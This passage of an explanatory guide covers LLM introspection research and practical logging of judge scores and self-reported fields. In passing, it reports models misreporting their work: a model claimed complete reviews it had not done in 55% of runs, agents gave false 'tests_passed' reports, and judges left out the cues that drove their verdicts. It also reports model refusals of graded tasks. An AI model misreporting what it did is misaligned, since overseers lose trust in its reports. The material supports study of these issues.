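Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, used concept injection. Researchers take a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the model's activity. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought, and compare its answers with those from control trials without an injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes correctly reported the injection and named the concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false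 alarms.

With those rates, a "yes" is informative and a "no" is nearly worthless. If researchers inject a concept in half of the trials and the model answers "no", the chance that they injected one is still high:

```
0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%
```

A correct detection also doesn't make the rest of the answer true. When Opus 4.1 described an injected concept as "overly intense", Anthropic warned that this detail might be an embellishment prompted by the question.

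Later studies reproduced the detection in open models, but their interpretations differ. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injections changed the probabilities of the possible answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though its written answers usually said there was no injection. Two larger models also showed signs of detection. The same paper cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text they are reading, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying its source. An injection may also simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports Godet's 2025 finding that a model could still do better than chance on a version of the test without yes-or-no answers.

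The ability also depends on training. In a 2026 study by Rivera and Africa, a light form of fine-tuning raised detection accuracy to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the model named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't seen in training. This shows that models can learn to report one kind of artificial change, which is a much narrower ability than reporting whatever affected a particular score.

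In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to a judge's work. They trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked the models how much weight they gave each one. The models could report the weights accurately. Further training improved the reports, and the improvement partly carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the models hadn't learned through fine-tuning.

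These results seem to conflict with the finding that the judges hardly ever mentioned the labels that changed their verdicts, but the questions differed. Plunkett and colleagues asked directly for a number for each attribute, while the judges gave a free-form reason and could leave the label out. A support team could ask its judge how much the signature affected the score, from 0 to 100, but it would have to compare the answers with a cue-swap test before using them.

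### Fields called "uncertainty" and "mood"

An `uncertainty` field can be useful even if nobody knows what it reflects inside the model. The team can test it against human labels, just as it would test a confidence figure.

A `mood` field is harder to justify, because there is no agreed event to check it against. If the schema requires a value, the model will supply one, just as it supplies a duration for `seconds_taken`. The injection experiments don't show that models have moods or can report them.

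The team can still test whether the field predicts anything. If an agent writes "frustrated" more often in jobs where many tool calls failed, the count of failed calls is the better field, because software records it and its meaning is clear. The team can also give the same transcript to a different model and ask it to fill in the agent's mood. If the two models usually agree, the agent's report probably adds little to the transcript. Barak and colleagues propose a similar comparison for confessions but haven't run it yet.

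The team should remove any field that fails these tests. If they keep it for research, a name such as `model_written_mood` would at least stop people from mistaking it for a measurement, and no alarm should depend on it.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

An average can change because the replies changed, the judge changed, or different records went missing. The log needs enough information to tell these causes apart. OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for the model the client requested and the model that responded, and both are worth storing because a general model name may later refer to a new version. OpenTelemetry also has an attribute for a prompt's name, but the team will probably need its own fields for the versions of the prompt and the schema.

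The team can keep a fixed sample of labelled replies and have both the old and new judges score it to find out how much the new judge changes the scores. Suppose the average score rises from 3.8 to 4.2 in the month the company changes its judge. On 200 fixed replies, the old judge averages 3.9 and the new one 4.2, so about 0.3 of the 0.4-point rise probably comes from the judge. If the differences between the two judges' scores for the same reply have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of that 0.3 is 0.8/√200, or about 0.06. The remaining 0.1 is too small to count as evidence that the replies improved.

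The team has to score the sample with the old judge before the provider retires that model. It should also add recent replies to the sample periodically, since older ones may not resemble what the chatbot writes now. Rescoring the sample each month, even without a planned change, can reveal unannounced changes. An agent's rate of false `tests_passed` reports likewise applies only to one version of the model and its software, so the team should start a new count after an upgrade.

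Missing scores can move an average without any change in quality. Suppose 900 ordinary replies average 4.2, and 100 replies to abusive customers average 2.0. The old judge scores them all:

```
(900 × 4.2 + 100 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 3.98
```

The new judge gives the same scores but refuses to grade 80 of the replies to abusive customers. If the software drops those records, the average becomes:

```
(900 × 4.2 + 20 × 2.0) / 920 = 4.15
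```

The average has risen by 0.17 points, although every reply and every remaining score is the same.

A refusal or an unreadable answer should therefore produce an event with no score and a reason in `error.type`, where OpenTelemetry allows custom values such as "refusal" or "parse_failure". Storing a zero would be as misleading as dropping the record. The team's software may have to set `error.type` itself, because a refusal can arrive with a success status code.

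The dashboard can then show the number of missing scores and the range of possible averages beside the reported average. If all 80 missing scores were 1, the overall average would be 3.90, and if all were 5, it would be 4.22. The old judge's 3.98 falls inside that range, so the data don't show an improvement. Having people score even 20 of the missing replies would narrow the range considerably.

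The same problem affects comparisons between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks in Smyth and colleagues' study, so its results come from 40 runs on the two document tasks instead of 100 runs on all five. It claimed a complete review in 55% of its runs, the highest rate of any model. A fair comparison would use the other models' results on the same two tasks.
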